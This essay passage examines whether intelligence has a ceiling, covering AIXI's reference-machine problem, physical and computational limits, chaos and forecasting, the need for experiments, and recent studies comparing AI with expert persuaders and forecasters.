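The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to define K, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, the choice matters little in the long run. One machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike says in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that there can be no such guarantee for AIXI.

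Suppose the three-environment example used a different reference machine, one that can describe chess in 3 bits but needs 10 for the buttons. The generalist's score would fall to about 0.063 and the chess specialist's would rise to about 0.131, so the specialist would now count as the more intelligent of the two.

Leike and Hutter found much worse cases. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that makes AIXI start out nearly certain that any other behaviour will bring zero reward for ever. They call this a dogmatic prior. If AIXI is about 99% certain, it expects less than 0.01 from trying something else, so it keeps doing nothing as long as it expects that to bring more than 0.01. Nothing it sees while doing nothing contradicts the prior, so it never learns that the prior is wrong. A pure predictor doesn't get stuck like this, because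 it sees the next observation whatever it predicted.

An AIXI built for one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on some reference machine. If human behaviour is computable, some reference machine puts us just below the maximum. Another can put us near the minimum by giving nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes whatever we do first. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

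They also prove that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in at least one, because for any agent, some environment rewards what it does and punishes the alternative. One system can therefore outperform another on every task only if the list of tasks is limited.

Legg and Hutter had already noticed that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. This seems reasonable, because a machine designed to deter AIXI from acting is an odd choice of reference machine. But nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural machines. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they could simulate one another, but the method gave no answer. If we instead require short translators to and from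 some standard machine, we still have to choose that machine.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually does as well as possible on average, whichever reference machine it starts with. However, it has to try actions that it calculates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

### Whether all computable worlds are the right test

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the average over all computable worlds might not measure the abilities we care about. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another has about 10^30 times less weight. If running a hospital takes a much longer program to describe than pressing buttons, a system could become far better at it than any doctor or manager and hardly raise its score. People might be close to the maximum on this measure but far from the best possible at medicine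 or engineering.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the measure could instead cover only tasks of current or future human interest. But a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, so they also mention a softer version that makes such tasks more likely. They accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually only as the range of tasks broadens, and only if it has the same training data.

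Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the dependence on a reference machine reveals a deeper mistake, computational dualism, which is treating software as a mind separate from the hardware that runs it. What a program does depends on how the hardware interprets it, so Bennett treats the mind as part of its environment and describes it only by its inputs and outputs. By his definition, an intelligent system needs few examples to find a policy (a way of responding) that also works in new cases.

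He argues that the best choice is the weakest policy that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the fewest responses. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) gives a calculation that supports this. Suppose the examples leave ten possible responses untested, and all 1,024 possible sets of correct responses are equally likely. A policy that permits six of the ten works if those six include every correct response, which is true in 64 cases, or 1 in 16. A policy that permits nine works in 512 cases, or half.

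Bennett's upper bound is the weakest correct policy in a vocabulary that can describe every aspect of the environment. He says this is unattainable in practice, because any system we can build has a finite vocabulary, and a very large one could make tasks intractable. He concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than people have theorised. But human brains are finite too, and we can't tell from his bound how far below it they are. The bound also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which Bennett defends by saying that the environment doesn't favour some goals over others. This assumption resembles the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorem, and it is no more neutral than a preference for simplicity if our world is full of regularities.

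### A continuum from people to AIXI

In a June 2026 report, since revised, Genewein and colleagues place AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single continuum of universal intelligence. They define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence as one that outperforms huge teams of experts in at most about a tenth of the time. They allow these experts only the technology of 2010, because otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence and let it do the work. AIXI is at the end of the continuum, which increasingly powerful systems could approach but never reach.

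The researchers use the continuum to explain what it would mean to do well on a wider and wider range of tasks. They don't try to calculate anyone's score or set exact thresholds. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they think real systems may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

They doubt that AI will level off near the human level, partly because of the advantages of digital systems. If progress stops, they expect the cause to be diminishing returns or limits on computing power. The theory of AIXI also gives this view some support. Training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited version of the universal prediction that AIXI relies on, and developers could add planning to the model. This suggests that current methods could lead to superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical barrier.

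The researchers call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Simple approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains, and today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning. Nobody knows where people are on the continuum, so we can't tell from it how much room there is above us. The expectation that AI will pass the human level therefore depends much more on the advantages of digital systems, and on how real systems perform, than on the existence of a mathematical maximum.

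## Limits set by physics, computation and unpredictability

AIXI reaches the top of its scale by using unlimited computing power, which no machine has. Genewein and colleagues list six limits that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | Nothing carries information faster than light |
| Real time | Experiments on animals or economies run at the pace of the animal or the economy |
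| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance | No measurement is perfectly precise |
| Complexity | Some problems take more steps than any computer could carry out |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

A superintelligence would therefore be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". But the researchers add that it is hard to tell from the list whether such a system could, for example, cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The ceiling claim depends on how far each limit lies above human ability.

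### Energy, memory and signal speed

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat,

k · T · ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on some 15 to 20 watts. A watt is a joule per second, so 20 watts allows at most

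20 / (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

bit erasures a second.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on how much computing power it would take to match the brain. He thought that 10^15 floating-point operations a second (additions or multiplications of the kind computers use for decimals) were more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at less than 10%. Landauer's figure is seven million times 10^15.

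That ratio compares different units, since a chip may erase thousands of bits in a single multiplication. At 10,000 bits per operation, the limit would allow only 700 times Carlsmith's central figure. If the brain's work amounted to 10^21 such operations per second, there would be no room for improvement. We can't say with any confidence how close the brain comes to the best possible use of 20 watts.

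But a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre has 50 million times as much. Today's chips are also far from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation uses about 240 million times that minimum at room temperature. The limit applies only to erasure. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation reversibly, erasing almost nothing, although nobody has built a practical machine that exploits this.

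Two other limits depend on mass and size. Hans Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10^50, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere's radius and energy limit how much information it can contain. For a sphere with the size and mass of a human brain, the limit is about 2 × 10^42 bits.

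| Quantity | Rough figure for a brain | Physical limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation on 20 watts at 37°C | 10^15 operations a second | 7 × 10^21 erasures a second | 7 million, in unlike units |
| Computation by 1.3 kg of matter | 10^15 operations a second | 1.8 × 10^50 bits a second | About 10^35, in unlike units |
| Memory in a brain-sized sphere | 3 × 10^15 bits | 2 × 10^42 bits | About 10^27 |
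| Signal speed | 100 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | 3 million |

The memory figure is LeCun's estimate for the brain's synapses. The second and third rows have almost no practical meaning. To reach Bremermann's limit, a computer would have to use its entire mass as energy for computing. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd analyzed a one-kilogram computer of this kind and compared it to a thermonuclear explosion.

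Engineers already get close to the physical limit on signal speed. A signal in a fast nerve fibre takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel the 15 centimetres from one end of a brain to the other. In that time, light travels about 300 kilometres through optical fibre. A machine the size of a small country could therefore exchange signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

A mind the size of the Earth couldn't also think much faster than a brain. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth by fibre, which would feel like more than a day to a mind running a million times faster than ours. A very fast mind has to be small, or else work like a group of people who write letters to one another. This limits Bostrom's speed superintelligence, but only at speeds and sizes far beyond those of any human brain.

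### Walsh and Yampolskiy on physical limits

Walsh includes physical limits among his six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He also grants that the limits on electronic or quantum machines are probably much higher than the chemical and biological limits on brains. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered each of the six, although he had made very similar arguments himself two years earlier. His reply on physics is that the limits may lie so far off that no machine gets near them in practice, in which case they wouldn't visibly slow anything down. The figures above mostly bear him out. (He also suggests that physical constants may be changing, for which there is no accepted evidence.)

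Walsh also suggests that intelligence might have a limit that emerges from its own complexity rather than from a law of physics. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 on the stable relationships one person can maintain. This is an odd example for his purpose, because Robin Dunbar derived the number from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. If the correlation holds, a larger brain could manage more relationships. The number is also uncertain. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer data and methods and got ranges spanning 2 to 520 people.

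All four rows of the table concern speed, energy or memory, but more of these may not make a system smarter. Walsh thinks speed alone wouldn't. He says a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, an idea he adapts from the writer Vernor Vinge. Yampolskiy calls this speculation until someone tests it on a simulated dog. He points out that an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s was too slow to recognise live speech, but a faster processor can do it. He also cites a man who seemed to be missing most of his brain but was close to normal.

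The medical case is weaker than it sounds. The man's IQ was 75, and fluid had squeezed his brain tissue against the skull over many years, which isn't the same as removing it. The processor is a better example, but the faster one still needs a speech-recognition program. The physical limits allow enormously more powerful hardware, but we can't infer from them what software would do with it.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

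Suppose a control panel has n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to find a setting that meets every condition, if there is one. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, and many problems in scheduling, design and logic can be rewritten as 3-SAT. The obvious method is to try all 2^n settings. The table shows how many switches various computers could handle in a day if testing each setting took one step.

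| Computer | Steps a second | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 16 |
| A fast chip | 10^15 | 66 |
| A million fast chips | 10^21 | 86 |
| One kilogram at Bremermann's limit | 10^50 | 182 |
| The whole Earth at Bremermann's limit | 8 × 10^74 | 265 |

A million is about 2^20, so with a million times more computing power we could handle only about 20 more switches. For a problem that takes n² steps, the same increase would let us handle an n a thousand times larger. This is the strongest form of Walsh's complexity argument, that even exponential growth in performance is not enough for some problems. Unlike the evolutionary argument, it applies to machines as much as to brains.

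The number of switches grows with the logarithm of computing power, so it has no upper bound, but the growth soon becomes imperceptible. Yampolskiy answers Walsh's example of ever-halving improvements by pointing out that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But that sum also grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

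The fastest methods with a proven guarantee solve 3-SAT in roughly 1.31^n steps, which is better than trying every setting but still exponential. With these methods, a million times more computing power can handle about 50 extra switches instead of 20. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that the worst cases will always take exponential time. More exactly, there is some number c greater than 1 such that no method solves every case of 3-SAT in fewer than c^n steps once n is large. Nobody has proved it, but theorists have used it to derive hundreds of results about how hard other problems are.

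Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced "candidate refutations" of the hypothesis in 2026, but they don't present the hypothesis as refuted. They also don't describe the two candidate refutations as formalised in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, although they describe an AI-written proof of a different conjecture that way. Someone has to check the proof, because the hypothesis concerns the worst cases as n grows without limit, and running a proposed method on examples can't settle that.

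If a refutation held up, the theoretical results that assume the hypothesis would lose their support. A method that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps, for instance, would refute it. Under the table's assumptions, a fast chip could then handle about 4,400 switches in a day, and a million chips about 7,400. But 3-SAT would still not necessarily be easy in the usual technical sense, which requires the number of steps to grow no faster than a fixed power of n. A new method might also beat the existing ones only for values of n too large ever to come up. And some problems take exponential time whether or not the hypothesis is true. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size.

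### Why worst cases seldom decide the matter

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results of this kind are a poor guide to how capable AI could become. They describe the worst case as problems grow without limit, while people usually want a good answer to an ordinary case of limited size. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, but in 2006 a team led by David Applegate and William Cook found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Keld Helsgaun has found a tour of 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

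Gwern also observes that a small advantage in skill can be decisive when two sides compete, and that a clever agent can often avoid a hard problem by solving a different one. In codebreaking, for example, trying every possible 128-bit encryption key, a common type, would take more than ten billion years at 10^21 guesses a second. Cryptographers designed the typical case to be as hard as the worst. No amount of intelligence makes guessing faster unless the cipher has a flaw, so thieves steal the password or find a bug in the software instead.

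Walsh anticipates much of this. He accepts that most complexity results concern worst cases and that AI relies on rules of thumb, but he says, correctly, that there are limits to how good those rules can be. If someone sets the switches in 3-SAT at random, each condition has a 1 in 8 chance of failing, so on average the setting meets seven eighths of them. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that no fast method can guarantee noticeably better results on every list, even when some setting meets all the conditions, unless the whole family of problems to which 3-SAT belongs is easy. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence that had to answer quickly.

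Yampolskiy thinks that quantum computers, or machines of some undiscovered type, would avoid these limits, but he is mostly wrong about quantum computers. The best quantum method for searching through the 2^n settings of n switches takes about 2^(n/2) steps. It can therefore handle twice as many switches in the same number of steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. In the 1990s theorists proved that no quantum method can do better by blind search. Researchers have found much larger quantum speed-ups only for particular problems, such as factoring large numbers.

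His argument is stronger for problems that no program can solve. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have failed to settle that conjecture since 1742. Turing's result rules out only a method that works for every program, which people don't have either. It doesn't prevent a person or a machine from settling Goldbach's conjecture one day. As Yampolskiy says, a system doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems to count as superintelligent, and there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

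### How better measurement buys forecast time

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If the first measurement is off by e, the error doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, then it is useful for

d · log₂(E / e)

days. Halving the first error always adds d days, however good the measurement already was. With a doubling time of two days and an E 32 times as large as e, the forecast lasts ten days. Measuring about a thousand times more accurately adds ten doublings and stretches it to 30 days. Sotala puts the same point the other way round: for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements.

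How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted depends on how long errors take to double. The solar system is also chaotic, but its errors grow slowly enough that next year's calendar is reliable. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in 100 million years.

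For the weather the situation is worse than the formula suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that no improvement in measurement, however great, could push forecasts past a finite limit. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, and errors in small ones grow faster. Measuring finer detail therefore buys less and less time. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 1,000 kilometres wide to features twice as wide, and that each time the width halves, the same step takes only 63% as long, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. Knowing ever finer detail then adds

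5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 + … ≈ 13.5 days

in total, even if the detail extends down to the last gust of wind. (The five days are invented for the example.) Lorenz's own model gave about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

More recent estimates are similar. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about two weeks. Useful forecasts then reached roughly ten days ahead, and Zhang's team calculated that reducing the initial error tenfold would extend them by up to five days. Falko Judt's 2020 simulations gave a limit of about 17 days for the middle latitudes and the poles, and more than 20 days for the tropics.

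Results from an AI weather model have since cast some doubt on these figures. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, and obtained forecasts that kept some skill for more than 30 days. But they chose the adjustments by working back from the weather that had occurred, so no forecaster could have used them at the time. Tobias Selz and George Craig had shown in 2023 that a similar AI model failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, which is the source of Lorenz's limit. A model without that growth would make the weather seem predictable further ahead than it is.

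Weather forecasting therefore has a nearby limit, perhaps a week beyond the best current forecasts, which supports the sceptic's case. But those forecasts rely on supercomputers and satellites, and improvements to these tools have added only about a day of useful range per decade. Someone looking at the sky without instruments can hardly predict the weather past tomorrow, so even here the limit is well above unaided human ability.

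### Whether limits on prediction make intelligence less useful

Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence have each argued from such limits that more intelligence soon stops helping. Past a certain point, predicting further ahead requires a mind to consider exponentially more possibilities, and noise inevitably accumulates in its models. On this view, a superhuman intelligence might not have much of an advantage over humans.

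Sotala accepts the limits but denies that people are close to them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. The best, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, so they can't have weighed vastly more factors than everyone else, and predicting three times as far ahead evidently didn't take exponentially more thought.

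This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters are well short of the limit, but it doesn't show how far short the superforecasters are. According to Sotala, the accuracy of forecasts of world politics declines towards chance at three to five years. A machine might extend that range a great deal or hardly at all. Sotala gives some reasons to expect an improvement. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people who simulate events in their heads seldom handle more than about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is small. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables, although more variables don't guarantee a better forecast, as the weather shows.

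Predictability also depends partly on the predictor. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork before modern meteorology provided theories and measurements. Sotala thinks individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, and cites a 2015 study in which a program judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. Such improvements would not make everything predictable. As an example, he mentions a question nobody can answer, which is how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

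If returns to intelligence were already diminishing at the human level, we would expect the most able people to achieve little more than the very able. Sotala reports figures from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 Americans who did exceptionally well on tests as children.

| Group | Doctorates | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
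| General population | 1% | | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | | | 19% |

These results count against Chollet's claim that extreme IQs bring no extra impact. They can't prove that ability was the cause, since gifted children may also get better teaching and more encouragement. They also cover only the human range, while the question about AI concerns intelligence beyond it. Sotala sees no reason for the benefit to stop at the top of that range, because the limits on human brains are unrelated to how useful further intelligence would be.

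### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

Kelly's objection to "thinkism" is that some knowledge has to come from slow experiments, however well a mind reasons. He gives two reasons why simulating the experiments on a fast computer wouldn't solve this. First, a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Second, somebody has to test the simulation against the real process, which takes as long as the process itself.

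Leaving details out of a simulation is often harmless. Astronomers treat planets as points, ignore everything that happens on them, and simulate billions of years of orbits in weeks. We can't determine from Kelly's principle alone whether cells allow a similar shortcut, because that depends on how cells work. Kelly concedes that simulations can narrow down the promising ideas and that AI will accelerate science considerably, but he denies that progress will be instant.

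Better planning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to solve a problem, but Kelly is right that it cannot eliminate them. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds neutralises a poison, each test takes a month, and the laboratory can run only one test at a time. A researcher who tests the compounds one by one may need 999 tests, or 83 years. A researcher who tests a mixture of half the compounds to see which half contains the antidote, and repeats this with the remaining candidates each month, needs at most ten tests, which is about a hundred times faster. But a test with two possible outcomes can at best halve the possibilities, so if nothing else is known about the compounds, no plan can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests.

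People have also missed a lot in the data they already have. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had connected the two. He proposed fish oil as a treatment from reading alone, and in 1989 a small trial found that it helped some patients. On a much larger scale, AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment, and DeepMind has used it to predict more than 200 million others. Both examples relied on earlier experiments, and Swanson's idea needed a new one to confirm it.

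Sotala makes a related reply to Bill Hibbard, who argued that an AI would have to learn slowly because knowledge comes from interacting with the world. Sotala points out that chess players spend more time studying old games than playing new ones. They guess a grandmaster's next move and then look it up, which gives them feedback without an opponent. An AI could similarly learn about people from the vast record of their online conversations. Mathematics and software security need even less contact with the world. Sotala grants that physics would probably require new experiments, but suggests that an AI might gain enough from the fields that don't.

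Kelly's bottlenecks limit what intelligence can achieve rather than intelligence itself. A doctor with perfect judgement would still have to wait for laboratory results, and a perfect poker player loses many hands. When such limits constrain the outcome, minds of very different ability get similar results, so a lack of dramatic results is poor evidence about a mind's ability.

Such limits matter less when people and machines compete, because they apply to both sides. Sotala thinks no system could draw up a master plan that foresees every contingency, as fictional geniuses tend to do. But players of most games can't work out a winning strategy before the first move either. The better player wins by responding well to each position, and needs to look only a little further ahead than the opponent.

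## How far AI systems have passed the best humans

When Kelly complained in 2017 that nobody had evidence for superhuman AI, the clearest cases of machines beating experts came from board games. Researchers have since compared AI systems with experts at arguing, forecasting and mathematics. Such comparisons are most informative when they test an earlier prediction, because nobody can then pick the task to suit the result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made such a prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

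### A ceiling claim that names its tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far outperforms people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks resemble chess. In many other tasks, they argue, people already perform close to the limit, and the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from randomness in the world. For example, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

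The condition about self-interest is easy to overlook. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests in which people only say whether they believe a claim, which requires no sacrifice, or donate a small bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. The forum essay *ai is not normal technology* objects that this is true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. But we can test whether the person still contributes anything. According to the essay, human partners stopped being useful to chess engines around 2013.

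### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI and funded the project. The team registered the experiments in advance and published the data behind the results.

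In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

All 56 debaters among the human persuaders had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

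| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

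In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's lead in the policy conversations seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across all groups, persuaders who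 made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. If human persuaders were near a limit set by the unpredictability of their audience, writing more and faster would not have changed the same audience's views by half as much again. People may still be near the best possible for anyone who types at human speed, but that limit doesn't apply to machines.

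The experiments hardly tested their actual prediction, so it still stands. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and a £1 bonus is the kind of small donation they had already dismissed. We can't infer from these results that an AI could talk someone into handing over their savings.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

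Text conversations between strangers may also suit AI unusually well. A debater speaking at 150 words a minute could say in two minutes what the AI wrote in one reply, so the difference in output would be much smaller in speech. The researchers didn't test whether the AI's lead would shrink too.

### The Metaculus Cup

Forecasting is a cleaner test because predictions can be checked against what happens. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, reported that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own benchmark, meaning that the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

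On 5 September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. Hundreds of entrants forecast a wide variety of events, including whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

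This comes closer to refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than the persuasion experiments do, but it doesn't refute it. The cup was an open contest on mixed subjects, while they predicted that AI wouldn't clearly beat trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Luck also matters over a single season. Three AI systems in the top five are harder to put down to luck than one, although systems built on similar language models tend to be right and wrong together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

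Betting profits are even harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but it could have been luck, and reporters seldom hear from people who lost their money. FutureSearch, the company behind the AI that finished fifth, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

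Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may not hold for long, even with its emphasis on people with tools. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that AI beat the human forecasters at judging the ventures' prospects, and that adding a human to the AI made the forecasts worse. This is only indirect evidence about elections. It is also getting harder to compare AI with humans working without it, because the best human forecasters already use AI for research.

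AI does less well on conditional questions than on traditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. They matter more to anyone choosing a policy, since they are about what the choice would change. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them, but expect it to improve gradually as it becomes more capable.

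### How much better a forecaster could be

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning and a forecaster knows this exactly. The forecaster's average score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24,

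which is barely better than saying 50%. For an event with a 99% chance, a forecaster who knows the odds averages about 0.01. How much a superior forecaster can gain therefore depends on whether the questions are more like the match or the near-certainty.

Daniel Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most of the things we want to predict are like the match. In 2010 he and his colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American sport and box-office takings. The markets were only 3% to 6% better. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters, at least in the next couple of years.

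The essayist Scott Alexander disagrees in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close, which makes sport unusually hard to predict. The markets in Reeves's sports data beat always forecasting 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on their questions.

That leaves the professionals with an average score of about 0.12. If every question were a coin weighted to land on one side 86% of the time, and the professionals always knew which side was favored, 0.12 would be the best score they could expect. If the outcomes depended on facts that a better-informed forecaster could discover, most of the 0.12 would be avoidable. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the error is irreducible.

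Alexander tries to estimate the limit by supposing that AI improves on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on its predecessor. He uses a scale based on Metaculus scores, but many of the values are rough or guessed.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general-purpose AI model | 20 |
| Best specialised AI forecaster | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
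| Best human team, in good conditions | 40 to 50 |
| Best possible AI, by three guesses | 56, 65 or 85 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Alexander drew up this scale before AI won the cup. He reached 56 by assuming a gain like that of prediction markets over simple models, and 65 by assuming a gain like that of the best human team over the best forecasters of 2010. He based 85 on how far chess engines have passed grandmasters. To show what the numbers mean, he imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens. On average, the three hypothetical AIs would have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. Even under the most generous guess, AI would be far from perfect at prediction, although an edge of a few percentage points is worth a lot to someone who makes many bets.

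*ai is not normal technology* questions whether our own failures show how random the world is. Computer programs had seemed stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structure until AlphaFold reached about 90%, so the earlier limit was not a property of proteins. The 40% was the record of those earlier programs, not of people working by hand. The example is a good reason not to treat the best human score as the limit, but it can't show that elections are as predictable as proteins.

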